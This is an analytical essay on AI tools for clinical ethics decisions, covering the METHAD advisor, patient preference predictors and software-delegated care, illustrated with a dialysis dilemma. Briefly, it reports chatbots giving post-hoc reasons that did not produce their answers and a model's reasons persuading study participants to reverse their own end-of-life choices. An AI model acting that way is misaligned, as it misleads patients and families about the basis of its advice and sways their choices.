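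The program multiplies the values feeding into each node by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a new value between 0 and 1. It repeats this for every node until the values stop changing. It then reports the value of one output node, where 0 means strongly against the proposed treatment and 1 means strongly for it. The team counted 0.5 or more as approval.

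The advice therefore depends on the 54 weights. To find them, Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections and recorded the inputs and a verdict on the treatment for each. Many of the collections included suggested verdicts. Where one didn't, the team's own ethicists entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. The team had also considered court judgments and public surveys, but courts also rely on things that don't matter ethically, and they thought surveys could not convey enough detail. They added variants of the cases with a single value changed, so that training would show which inputs made a difference.

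The team fitted the model with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, runs each set on the training cases and keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the recorded verdicts. It then combines these into a new generation, makes a few random changes and repeats the process until the results stop improving. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases, and nobody could have said what its internal nodes stood for.

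### The dialysis case on METHAD's form

METHAD assesses one treatment at a time, so the user would ask about dialysis. Care without dialysis would come in only as what happens if she doesn't have it. The main entries would look something like this:

| What the user enters | In the dialysis case |
|---|---|
| Gain in life expectancy, and how likely it is | About a year; nobody disputes the forecast |
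| Loss of quality of life, and how likely it is | Large in the doctor's view, smaller in the daughter's |
| Whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one | A slider, for a woman who has said she wants both |
| The patient's decision-making capacity, on a four-step scale | "Fully capable" in one version, "not capable" in the other |
| How well her written instructions fit the decision | She has written none |
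| How well the surrogate knows her wishes | The daughter has heard half of them |

Meier and colleagues mention dialysis as a treatment that prolongs life but makes it worse, and they designed the slider for such trade-offs. But the daughter and the doctor disagree about where to set the slider. Someone has to settle this value conflict, at least roughly, before METHAD can calculate anything. The program then combines that answer with the risks, the patient's capacity and other factors, which is useful but falls short of solving the dilemma.

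A patient who has capacity can set the slider herself. She might well find this helpful, since nobody seems to have asked her to compare the two things directly. But once she has set it, she has nearly made the decision, and METHAD is meant to give great weight to a competent patient's own choice anyway.

Once the mother is confused, her daughter's view is supposed to count in proportion to how well the daughter knows her wishes, and somebody has to rate that knowledge. If the user treats the wishes as unknown, the recommendation should rest only on the expected benefits and harms, so the estimate of lost quality of life matters a great deal. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that several inputs are subjective, so the result will vary with the user. The daughter and the doctor could both fill in the form honestly and each get a recommendation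 that supports what they already thought.

### How often it agreed with the ethicists

The team trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits. Its approvals and rejections matched the recorded verdicts in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Each test used 23 of the 69 cases, so 75% means about six disagreements per test. The drop from 92% is unsurprising, since each training set had about 46 cases for setting 54 weights.

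In testing, METHAD matched the verdict 92% of the time when a patient refused treatment, 83% on withholding or withdrawing treatment, 60% on futile treatment (treatment very unlikely to achieve anything worthwhile), and 27% on mental health. These differences are rough because there were only nine futility cases and three mental health cases. The scoring is also rough, since an output of 0.55 counts as agreeing with a verdict of 1.0, while 0.45 counts as disagreeing with a verdict of 0.6.

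When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, early versions of METHAD scored treating them anyway 0.3 to 0.6 too high compared with the recorded verdict. In most of the training cases, a treatment with large benefits and few side effects had been the right choice, and too few cases showed a refusal overriding those benefits. The team reduced the error by adding more variants in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

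The program could be corrected because the ethicists already knew what it should have recommended. In a case where they didn't know, nobody could have told whether the weights needed correcting.

Coin and Dubljević suspect that a bias towards treatment remains. They attribute it partly to the lack of a neutral midpoint, since every output counts as a yes or a no. Their other explanation is that the map counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and leaves out fairness. This probably matters more than the missing midpoint.

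### Why METHAD leaves out justice

Meier and colleagues deliberately omitted the fourth principle, justice. People disagree about what counts as a fair share of medical resources, and countries have built different answers into their health systems. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most quality-adjusted years of life from its budget, while the United States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. A justice node would have committed METHAD to one side of a political argument. The team left questions of cost to the user, and observed that fair distribution rarely matters much when a committee discusses an individual patient.

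In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call any such omission unethical because unequal access to care affects the cases on which the program would advise. They offer as a better model a system they helped develop, which supports committees that decide who may use people's genetic data. The system applies the same terms to every applicant, so applicants can predict a refusal and have something definite to appeal against.

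The example is good evidence for consistent procedures, but it doesn't show how to add justice to METHAD. The data committees apply permissions that donors have already given and don't have to choose between theories of fair shares. Leaving justice out does the 82-year-old no harm as long as the dialysis centre has room. If two patients needed the last place, METHAD would assess each of them without considering the other.

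### What a committee can learn from advice it rejects

The best argument for machine advice is that it can help people explain their decisions, even when the advice is wrong. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, point out that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from or how much each factor contributed. A program like METHAD displays the weight it gives each factor. Suppose it recommends following a patient's wishes and the committee disagrees. The members can see the weights for autonomy and beneficence, and they have to say why beneficence deserves more in this case. Even if they reject the recommendation, they may be able to give the family a clearer explanation.

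A committee could get some of this benefit from a blank form with the same headings. The program also gives the committee a definite position to argue against, which probably makes the argument harder to skip.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are much less hopeful that such a program would improve the decisions themselves. They compare it with software that reads lung scans, which can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans on which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. METHAD's training contains only the verdicts of committees, or guesses at them, with no equivalent of the later test, so at best the program can imitate committees. Imitation would still help a hospital with no committee available at night. Pooling the verdicts of many committees might also remove the quirks of any one of them, though not a mistake that they all share.

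They also worry about hard cases. Most of the training cases had fairly obvious answers, and the trade-offs that people accept in easy cases may not carry over to difficult ones. Their example is the British baby Charlie Gard, where the question was whether three months of painful intensive care could be worth a tiny chance of an acceptable life. For cases like this, they suggest that the program could show which weights lead to continuing treatment and which lead to stopping, so that people who disagree can better understand why. This would suit the dialysis case well, because the family would learn how far the slider has to move before the recommendation changes, and could discuss which side of that point the mother is on.

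They also propose going beyond imitation by training a system on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about simple cases. People judge simple cases easily but lose track of the details in long ones, whereas a program could apply the patterns it learned from simple cases to all the details at once. That might make it more consistent than a committee. Whether it would also be right more often depends on whether the original judgments were right.

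### Weights without reasons

Byrnes and Robinson accept that METHAD's weights are visible, but deny that seeing them explains anything. One of them, working as a clinical ethicist, met a 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth. While in hospital for something minor, he grew tired of medical routines and began refusing his HIV drugs. The thought of letting him stop distressed the nurses as much as the thought of forcing him. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, particularly if one dose is enough. But this patient would need the drug twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could not work in the long run without his cooperation. The nurses could give that reason to his family and their colleagues.

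A program might have reached the same verdict and reported that autonomy outweighed beneficence. According to Byrnes and Robinson, this is like explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. The whole problem was to decide which consideration mattered more, so saying that one outweighed the other only restates the verdict.

They go too far when they add that not even the programmers could work out why the weights came out as they did. Meier and colleagues did so for refused treatment, tracing the error to a shortage of cases in which autonomy took priority. But that explanation concerns the training data and gives a nurse no reason to think that autonomy *should* take priority, so the main objection still stands. Alison Hills would make the same objection to a daughter who accepts a program's answer without understanding it.

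Byrnes and Robinson consider using a language model to explain the recommendations of a program that gives no reasons of its own. They compare the result to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Those may be genuine reasons for a caesarean, but they aren't why he recommended one.

That is a good argument against treating the explanation as an account of how the program reached its verdict, but a less convincing one for calling the explanation useless. The daughter wants to know whether dialysis is right for her mother, and she can examine a good reason wherever it came from. The greater danger is that a chatbot will defend dialysis if told to, and would have defended the alternative just as fluently. She would do better to ask for the case on both sides before seeing any verdict.

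### Advice without authority

Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about how much authority the advice should have. If staff may ignore it, they will follow it only when it matches what they already think, so they may as well not ask. If they must follow it, nothing protects patients when the advice is wrong, as it sometimes will be. A hospital could employ ethicists to check the output, but the program was supposed to save the hospital that expense.

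The second half of the dilemma is persuasive, but hardly anyone who defends machine advice wants it to be binding. The first half would also count against human ethicists, since staff may ignore them too. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist gives reasons, which staff feel some pressure to answer, and can learn things about the patient that don't fit on a form. Both differences are real, but people also learn from an unexplained second opinion if it surprises them. A doctor who was sure that dialysis was wrong has a reason to reconsider if a program trained on committee verdicts recommends it. He may also defer too easily because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

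In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) call METHAD "a classic example of technical sweetness", echoing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that people build what is "technically sweet" and only afterwards argue about what to do with it. They say the Munich team never explained why ethical decisions needed an AI tool, and they call the matter a "non-problem" in their subtitle.

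Some hospitals have no ethicists, and staff struggle with these decisions, so it is hard to accept that there is no problem. The criticism is fairer if it concerns the kind of help that is missing. The nurses in the HIV case already had two verdicts to choose from and needed somebody to help them think.

*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* raises a related concern about medical AI in general. If designers build the ethics into a system, doctors may conclude that they have no ethical thinking left to do, and the deliberation moves from the ward to the design team. METHAD is less exposed to this than most systems because its users can inspect the map and change it, though a busy doctor probably won't.

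### The wider range of reasons

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collected the reasons for and against such tools from 44 publications. Twenty were commentaries, and only one of the articles reported empirical research. The publications discussed five tools, of which only METHAD had been built.

Many of the arguments for and against such advice predict opposite effects. Advice might relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding, or it might add to their distress by contradicting them. It might train doctors to notice ethical issues, or deprive them of the practice they need to learn this skill. It might reduce bias, or repeat the bias in its training data, and a hospital could even adjust it to recommend options that suit the budget. Evidence could settle most of these disagreements, but in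 2023 there was almost none. Few of the publications raised concerns about opaque systems, and hardly any discussed how people would use the advice, although both topics are prominent in the literature on ordinary decision support.

Benzinger and colleagues also note that the evidence is hard to get because researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of human ethics consultation, so they have no baseline to compare a machine with. A trial could still measure simpler things, such as how long families wait for advice and whether they understand the decision afterwards.

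### Disputes over futile treatment

The more recent *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes several smaller roles for AI in disputes where doctors think further treatment is futile and the patient or family disagrees. Its co-authors include Earp and Savulescu, who also co-wrote the earlier commentary on METHAD. Stopping life-sustaining treatment usually means that the patient dies, and the rules on when doctors may stop it vary. Texas lets a doctor stop after consulting an ethics committee, while Canada generally doesn't allow doctors to stop on their own authority.

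People mean different things by "futile". Some mean that the treatment has very little chance of working, others that the life it would preserve is too poor, and doctors sometimes use the word when their real reason is cost. Prince and colleagues don't choose between these meanings. They ask what AI could contribute under each:

- Where the chance of success is in question, better forecasts could show whether the treatment falls below a threshold that people have already agreed.
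- Where quality of life is in question, a program could set out the patient's goals beside what medicine can achieve, and list the points on which the two sides agree and differ. Another could estimate what a patient without capacity would have wanted.
- Where cost is in question, a model could compare the expected benefit with the expense, which would at least bring the real reason into the open.
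- Where the two sides are stuck, a program could compare their views with a survey of the local community, to help judge whether the family's request is reasonable.

Proponents of this view insist that the model is a decision aid and that doctors or courts must keep the final responsibility. No model can determine how small a chance is too small, or what use of money is fair.

The proposal is most convincing for disputes about facts, where a list of who believes what could resolve a misunderstanding before it reaches an ethics committee. In the dialysis case, the list would only show that the daughter and the doctor disagree about what matters, which they may already know.

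The community survey is the most doubtful part. It can show that a request is unusual, but a patient with unusual religious beliefs may have good reasons for making it. A hospital that treats rare requests as unreasonable would fail the patients who most need protection from the majority.

One of the risks Prince and colleagues discuss is particularly serious for judgments of futility. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. The death is recorded as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model predicts death more confidently for similar patients. Human doctors already make this error, but a widely used model could spread it to many hospitals. Developers could give less weight to deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment, or look for patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a prediction of death. Patients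 of the second kind will probably become rarer as doctors come to trust the model.

A forecast can also complicate a dispute by adding a third opinion to the existing two. Prince and colleagues disagree with Byrnes and Robinson about opaque systems, arguing that a more accurate forecast may be worth having even if nobody can explain it, and that doctors often can't fully explain their judgments either. This is reasonable for a survival estimate, which doctors can check against what happened to earlier patients if they avoid the trap just described. It doesn't extend to a recommendation about whether survival is worth the suffering, which nobody can check that way.

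### From forms to chatbots

METHAD takes up to 20 numbers and returns one, whereas a doctor can now describe a case to a chatbot in ordinary language and get an answer in sentences. This weakens one of Byrnes and Robinson's objections, because the doctor can tell the chatbot about the mother's two conflicting statements, which can't be entered in METHAD's form.

Meier, who led the METHAD project, compares METHAD with ChatGPT. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT discussed a pregnant woman's refusal of a caesarean under each of the four principles, but it failed to distinguish a refusal that endangers only the patient from one that also endangers her baby. METHAD's early error also involved refusals by competent patients. Meier warns that one model's faults don't necessarily recur in its successors, so the test is weak evidence about the chatbots that doctors use in 2026.

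A more lasting difference is that people can inspect METHAD's weights, whereas a chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Meier's ideal tool would give both a precise verdict and a justification in words. Until such a tool exists and is much more accurate, he would use both kinds of system for teaching and leave real decisions to people.

Meier also criticizes many chatbots for listing arguments without recommending anything, because some situations call for a definite answer. That may be right in an emergency, but if people will decide anyway, the arguments are often more useful to them than a recommendation. For example, the daughter can do more with a good question for her mother's doctor, such as whether a trial month of dialysis is possible, than with a recommendation of 0.6.

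## The view that a machine may speak for a patient by predicting their wishes

People who hold this view agree that the patient's values should determine what a second year is worth to her. But once an infection has left her too confused to say, somebody else has to work out what her values imply, and they don't think it has to be a human.

In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) split substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that other people should act on the answer. The question looks like a forecasting problem. If a program can predict a patient's answer more reliably than her daughter can, then ignoring the program will more often mean giving patients treatment they would have refused, or withholding treatment they would have wanted. Unlike METHAD, which needed weights that reflect what ought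 to happen, a preference predictor only has to be right about what one patient would have decided.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when an important decision came up. Many of these patients have no usable advance directive.

### How well relatives guess

Researchers usually test surrogates by describing an imaginary illness to a healthy person, asking whether she would want a certain treatment, and asking her relative to predict the answer. Funer and Hempeler report that in a systematic review of such studies, relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Howard and colleagues, in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*, put relatives' accuracy at 54% to 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Prince and colleagues describe surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which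 is harsher than these figures justify.

Some of the error probably comes from relatives' own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. The daughter in the dialysis case, who wants her mother to have the second year, could easily make this mistake.

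These tests may be a little unfair to relatives. A daughter at the bedside knows which illness her mother has and may have watched her cope with it for months. But she is also frightened and short of sleep, so she could easily do worse there than in a study.

### Two ways to build a predictor

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the older design in 2014. Large surveys would ask people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which preferences, and estimate how likely a particular patient is to want a given treatment.

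In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, defend a newer design that they first proposed in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writings and records, which means training an existing model further on this small body of text so that its output shifts towards it. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the decision at hand.

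| | Survey-based predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The mother's age, religion, education and so on, compared with the survey answers of thousands of other people | Her emails, messages and medical notes, plus any interviews she gave about her values |
| What comes out | A probability, such as a 60% chance that she would decline dialysis (an invented figure) | An answer in words, possibly with reasons that refer to things she wrote |
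| Who sees it | Her doctor and her daughter | Her doctor and her daughter, if the daughter wants it or the mother had asked for it |

Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Both defaults are forms of delegation. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal that goes further and gives an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate, with priority over the family.

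Earp and colleagues are more cautious and want the program to supply evidence while people remain responsible for the decision. Ideally, the patient would have agreed in advance to the use of each kind of data. If she hadn't, a surrogate could consent for her, or the program could use only what she had made public. Hospitals could run the model on their own computers so that her emails wouldn't have to go to an outside company.

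### What the tests have found

In the best test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used statistical models and data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a personalised model added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

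This result is real but modest. Accuracy figures like this also depend on how evenly people's preferences are split. If 65% of a population want resuscitation, a program that answers yes for everybody will be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals. The comparison with partners is therefore more informative than the percentage. Earp and colleagues call the system a preliminary version of their own idea, but it is not a language model and did not use anyone's emails.

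*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a language model on resuscitation. The researchers asked 15 people aged 40 or over to "train" a program built on GPT-4o. Participants chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation. They saw the program's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding. The researchers put each person's latest answers into the next prompt, so the program did not really learn from them.

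Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%, a figure repeated in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had originally chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the program's reasons. The program's recommendations matched 56 of the 75 original choices, or 75%. A very crude rule that recommended resuscitation to everyone in the two scenarios with the better outlook, and to no one in the other three, would have matched nearly as many, 53 of the choices that Sim and colleagues list.

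The people who made the nine reversals were competent and were deciding about their own deaths, yet a few paragraphs of text changed their minds. A daughter who is unsure what her mother wanted would probably be at least as easy to persuade.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. A personalised predictor has to capture the differences between individuals, but *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a conference abstract, notes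 that earlier work of this kind used fairly uniform preferences and that it was still unclear whether a model could do this.

In Nolan's *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, language models advised surrogates on 50 simulated cases. Their advice scored 3.58 out of 5 for how well it reflected the patient's recorded values. The models were given these values, so the study tested their ability to apply them rather than discover them.

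Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study from outside medicine, in which language models imitated 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews with them. They suggest that if the models were about as accurate on medical choices as they were in the study, where they scored 85%, they would do much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well gets 68% right, which is about the same as the better estimates of relatives' accuracy.

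The personalised predictor has not been tested on real patients. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype, and NUS Medicine still describes the project as a proof of concept. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and newer ones may well do better, but no model can infer a wish if nothing in the data indicates it.

Testing on real patients will also be slow. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, where the researcher Ahmad hopes to build models that correctly predict patients' preferences about two-thirds of the time. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. Even then, as Earp and colleagues concede, someone who has been through a grave illness may answer differently than she would have before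 it.

### What doctors and families think of the idea

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat people without capacity. The doctors read about a hypothetical program that predicts patients' preferences from their medical records, for use when there is no valid directive and nobody knows much about what the patient wanted. They were hesitant about the program but did not reject it.

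When doctors in the survey described their hopes and fears in their own words, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for objectivity, while 146 feared that decisions would become less human, 55 that doctors would rely on the program too much, and 46 that its predictions would be wrong. More accurate software would therefore not remove the most common fear. One doctor observed that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too, and a program that leaves such decisions out of its predictions would represent many patients poorly.

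The doctors viewed human ethics consultation more favorably than the predictor. About 82% had access to ethics consultation, and 92% of those without access wanted it. The doctors judged the predictor from a short description, so these results don't show how doctors would behave with a working one on the ward.

Patients seem keener on predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. Some of those who objected worried that hospitals could use predictors to limit expensive treatment.

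### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose that 70% of women in their eighties decline dialysis (another invented figure). That is some evidence of what the mother would choose, but it isn't one of her own reasons for choosing it. Critics of the survey-based design say that surrogates should not only make the choice the patient would have made, but make it for reasons she would have accepted. She might reasonably resent it if her age and schooling were part of the reason she went without dialysis.

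The personalised design is meant to meet this objection, since it draws on what the patient wrote. Earp and colleagues also doubt that the reasons matter so much. It helps to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with little hope of recovery, even if nobody knows why. This is a fair point when the family knows his wish, but if they have only an estimate, they need the reasons to check it.

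Group statistics can also misrepresent the group itself. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making (2025)* notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A program trained on such orders could wrongly predict that patients who distrust hospitals want every treatment.

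Funer and Hempeler make a deeper objection, taken from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. An advance directive is an act, like signing a contract, and not merely evidence of what someone would like. A bank that could predict with 95% accuracy which customers would accept a loan still could not hold them to a loan they had not agreed to. Similarly, if a program correctly predicts that the mother would refuse dialysis, she still has not refused it.

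This seems right, and it means a prediction should never override a clear directive. But it applies equally to the daughter, whose guess is not her mother's choice either. Funer and Hempeler rank predictors below a patient's stated wishes but above her best interests, alongside other ways of working out what she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

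A prediction can carry the authority of a patient's choice only if the patient chose to have it used. If the mother had written "ask the predictor, and follow it if my daughter is unsure", following the prediction would mean following her instructions. At present, almost nobody has written such instructions.

It is also not obvious what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's point that the target should be the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would actually have said. They would not withhold an intravenous drug from a patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. This is humane, but it makes the program much harder to test, because a patient's own answers no longer show whether the prediction was right. Someone also has to decide which of a patient's wishes reflect her deeper values, for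 example whether the mother's dislike of clinics is a phobia or a value.

### Wishes that change with illness

Prince and colleagues cite a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same as their health changed, but about 30% of patients changed their minds unpredictably. A predictor trained on what the mother wrote at 70 may therefore predict wishes she no longer holds.

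Relatives have the same difficulty, although a daughter who visits every week may notice the change. Earp and colleagues reply that a program could include data from the last few weeks or months, when some patients have had little contact with their families. For those patients, the program could be more up to date than anyone who knows them. It would help less if the change began after the patient became too ill to write.

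*Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses intensive care after severe brain injury as its test case, criticizes existing designs for leaving out the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. It also reports that 18 years after predictors were first proposed, no hospital had adopted one. These practical gaps are probably as much the reason as philosophical doubts.

### Families who want help and families who don't

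Making these decisions leaves many surrogates with guilt and doubt. A prediction might relieve the daughter by giving her something besides her own judgment to rely on. Earp and colleagues suggest that it might particularly help if she had always deferred to a domineering mother and was now in charge.

Predicting a patient's wishes by machine could also make decisions harder for families. Critics expect relatives to find it hard to resist a direct answer from a program that is presented as knowing what the patient would want. A daughter who disagrees might feel that she has to prove the program wrong, especially if the doctor agrees with the prediction. Some relatives also see deciding as the last thing they can do for someone they love, and they would not want a hospital to take part of it away.

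Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction, unless the patient is known to have wanted it. They add that disagreeing with the prediction could be useful, because a daughter who has to explain why she differs may discover that she was thinking of her own needs. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict, because the relatives most likely to put their own wishes first are probably also most likely to decline to see the prediction.

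### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In May 2026, Marchegiani argued in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor fails whatever the patient left behind. If the patient's emails and records show what she would have wanted, people should read the relevant passages themselves. If the emails and records don't show this, the model will still answer, but it will fill the gap with patterns from its general training. The family then gets something like the survey-based predictor, but with answers that sound like the patient.

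Marchegiani adds that fine-tuning loses context. A joke, or a remark made during a bad week twenty years ago, becomes training text like any other, and afterwards it is hard to tell which passages produced the answer. Marchegiani instead proposes a "retriever", a program that searches the patient's writings for relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date, source and circumstances. The program would sort the statements into those for and against the treatment, and relatives and doctors would weigh them.

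Earp and colleagues' best example supports this proposal. They imagine a predictor that explains its answer with a 1990 email in which a man named John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. The email, rather than the prediction, would persuade John's family, and a search tool would find it without predicting anything.

The dilemma is harder to resolve when the evidence is scattered. Perhaps the mother never wrote about dialysis, but over thirty years she wrote hundreds of messages about independence, boredom, her own mother's death and how much she looked forward to visits. No single message settles whether she would want dialysis, but together they may be good evidence. A system that only retrieves the messages would leave the daughter to combine them, and relatives are not especially good at this. A system that predicts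 the mother's wishes might combine them better, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Even so, retrieval looks better for the dialysis case. If the mother had written down her two remarks, a retriever would show the daughter both, and the daughter would see that her mother was torn. A prediction of "no dialysis" would hide her uncertainty. The case for prediction is stronger when a patient has no relatives to read the retrieved remarks. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

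### Helping people say what they want earlier

Funer and Hempeler would rather use software to help people discuss and record their wishes while they still can, so that decisions can more often rest on patients' actual choices rather than on estimates of them. Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted advance care planning for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life treatment or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

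The two approaches can be combined. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. A wrong prediction would do little harm at that stage because she could cross it out, and a right one would become her decision once she had thought about it and signed. The main risk is that she signs without thinking or is swayed by the draft, as may have happened with the program in Sim and colleagues' study.

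Developers seem to be moving this way. Some of Sim's participants wanted the program to draw out their values or let them rehearse hard decisions, while others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute or acting as a proxy with human approval. NUS Medicine now calls its system a "patient co-pilot" that supports deliberation and points out inconsistencies in a person's stated wishes. A year before her infection, the mother could have used such a system to learn that her two wishes conflicted, then discussed the conflict with her daughter and doctor together.

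### Children without settled wishes

Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether prediction could also help with children. They discuss a case based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who developed heart failure after treatment for leukaemia. At 12 she refused a heart transplant, although her doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

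Substituted judgment doesn't fit young children, because they have never had the kind of settled values that a predictor tries to recover for an adult who has lost capacity. A program could only predict what a child will think later, and Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that this can't replace her consent. The prediction might still count as evidence about her best interests, or give an adolescent something to think about. They expect it to be most useful for children who understand a good deal but don't yet have full capacity.

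Even then, it is hard to say which future opinion should count, because the decision affects whether the patient survives and what she later thinks. If Hannah had kept refusing, she would not have lived to regret it at 18. A child who survives because doctors overrode her refusal may well be grateful, partly because of the life the treatment gave her. A program that considers only later regret will therefore tend to favour treatment, and predicting that she will come to accept it could help cause her to do so. Some ethicists also think that young people who have considered a decision carefully have a right to be wrong, in which case even a reliable forecast of regret would not justify overruling them.

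## The view that some decisions may be handed over when the system does better

A relative or a doctor usually still has to act on a preference predictor's answer. Some people would go further and let software make certain decisions without anyone checking each case, if it makes them better than people do. In the dialysis case, they might let a program adjust the woman's blood-pressure drugs once she has chosen her treatment. It is much less clear that the same argument would justify letting a program choose the treatment.

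### The patients whom caution harms

The argument starts from the fact that doctors differ in their judgments, get tired and make mistakes, and that some patients come to harm while waiting for a doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors make six harmful errors in a thousand decisions and a program makes four. Keeping the doctors in charge then harms two more patients in every thousand. Nobody can identify those two, but they are as badly off as anyone the program would have harmed, and people who insist on a human decision owe them a reason. Whether a doctor who overrules the better system is negligent is a separate legal question.

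The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a version of this argument by comparing AI renewal of prescriptions with how renewals happen in practice. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Pharmacists in most states may supply a refill on their own if they can't reach the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

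That estimate overstates the case because it counts everyone who misses their medicine, including those who forget it or dislike the side effects. Even Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the renewal company Doctronic, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who can't afford the drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

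The memo also mostly compares the program with hurried or poorly informed care. A program could do better than a hurried doctor and still do worse than one who knows the patient. The right comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise get. For someone with no doctor, the program only has to be better than going without.

A system that makes fewer errors overall can also do more harm to a particular group of patients. Six errors by doctors are probably six different mistakes, while four by a program may be the same mistake repeated in every patient with an unusual kidney condition. Those patients would be worse off under the program, and a hospital can exclude them from it only after somebody has noticed the pattern.

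### Better at what?

Showing that a system does better requires a measure of success. If a patient and her doctor want to keep her blood sugar within a certain range, researchers can compare how many hours it stays there under a doctor's care and under a program's. In this case, people have chosen the aim and the program is used to achieve it. Handing over the choice of aim is different, because researchers can't tell from those hours whether the range was the right aim.

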